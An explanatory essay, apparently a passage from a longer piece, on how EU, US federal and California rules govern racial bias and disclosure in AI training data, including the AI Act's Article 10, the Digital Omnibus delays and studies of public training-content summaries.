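The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. *Article 10*, an online edition of the amended text from the European Commission, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

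The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unexamined hiring program released before December 2027 for years.

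The case for Article 10 is that it concentrates on decisions that can deprive people of a job or their liberty, and requires the data to suit a particular purpose. A hospital in Finland, for example, needs a different collection of skin images from one in Brazil. But the article sets no minimum share for any group. A provider's dataset could closely match Finland's population and still contain very few pictures of dark skin, so proportional data would not guarantee an accurate diagnosis for Black Finns.

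Under Article 10, mainly officials will learn the racial composition of datasets. Providers must describe their datasets in technical documentation, for which the Act uses the word "datasheets", but they do not have to publish it. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain this documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work, but job applicants cannot.

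### Permission to record race

European data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. This made it difficult for anyone required to look for racial bias to do so. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a is already in force, so a company can start checking its data before Article 10 applies.

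The conditions are strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access, may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for tight limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

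These safeguards make sense, since a leaked list of people by ethnicity could be used to persecute the people on it, but they also make independent checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a company from giving the racial labels to an outside auditor, and once the labels are deleted, nobody can repeat the measurement. A company can still publish totals and error rates that identify nobody, but Article 4a does not require it to. For systems that are not high-risk, the article states that it creates no duty to look for bias.

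### Public summaries of training content

A separate European rule requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Companies name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. The obligation began in August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

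One stated purpose of the template is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. But providers need to describe the demographic characteristics of the overall data only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report. A provider that has never counted the people in its data by race can therefore leave race out. The template does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and it gives only three size ranges for images, the largest being "more than 1 billion". It also lets providers keep the details of their selection methods confidential, so a summary need not show whether a quality filter removed most of the African American English.

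The names of datasets and websites are still useful. If a company lists Re-LAION-5B, outsiders can consult or repeat the existing audits of LAION. A domain list dominated by American stock-photo agencies would also suggest where to look for gaps. Neither would reveal the racial composition of the data left after the company's own filtering. The argument for limiting disclosure is that full details would help competitors copy the company's work and would burden small developers. This argument is stronger against listing every source than against publishing a few percentages by group.

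In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents they found on 242 points.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
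| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the official summary. When asked whether it had used publicly available data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a company completed the template, so a company can score high without telling readers much about the people in its data. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed material, and the template requires little information about such material.

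Compliance improved once fines became possible. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, though the researchers had trouble finding them. The group's later page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counts 80 summaries but calls many of them vague or incomplete.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

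The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 10. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", instead sets conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy. The order treats manipulating racial representation in a model's output as a form of bias, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

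Supporters of the order can point to Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. The government has a good reason not to buy software that misstates history, and hidden instructions can distort answers without users noticing. But the order concerns how models behave, and much of the bias in this field enters before anyone writes an instruction. A model that shows nine out of ten engineers as men because its training captions did may look neutral simply because nobody adjusted it. A vendor might also hesitate to correct this skew for fear of losing a contract, although the order does not prohibit counting people in training data or collecting more varied data.

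Vendors can show compliance by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations. Those documents could reveal a rule that adds ethnic groups to prompts, but they need not include the racial composition of the training data.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover sources, the approximate number and type of items, collection dates, cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). General summaries protect trade secrets, and people can still learn from them whether a company trains on personal information.

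The law does not require a breakdown by race. If the wedding company trained an image generator on its 100,000 photographs, it could comply by stating that they came from a web search, show identifiable people and were filtered for quality. Customers would not learn the racial mix of the photographs or how often South Asian people appear in them as waiters.
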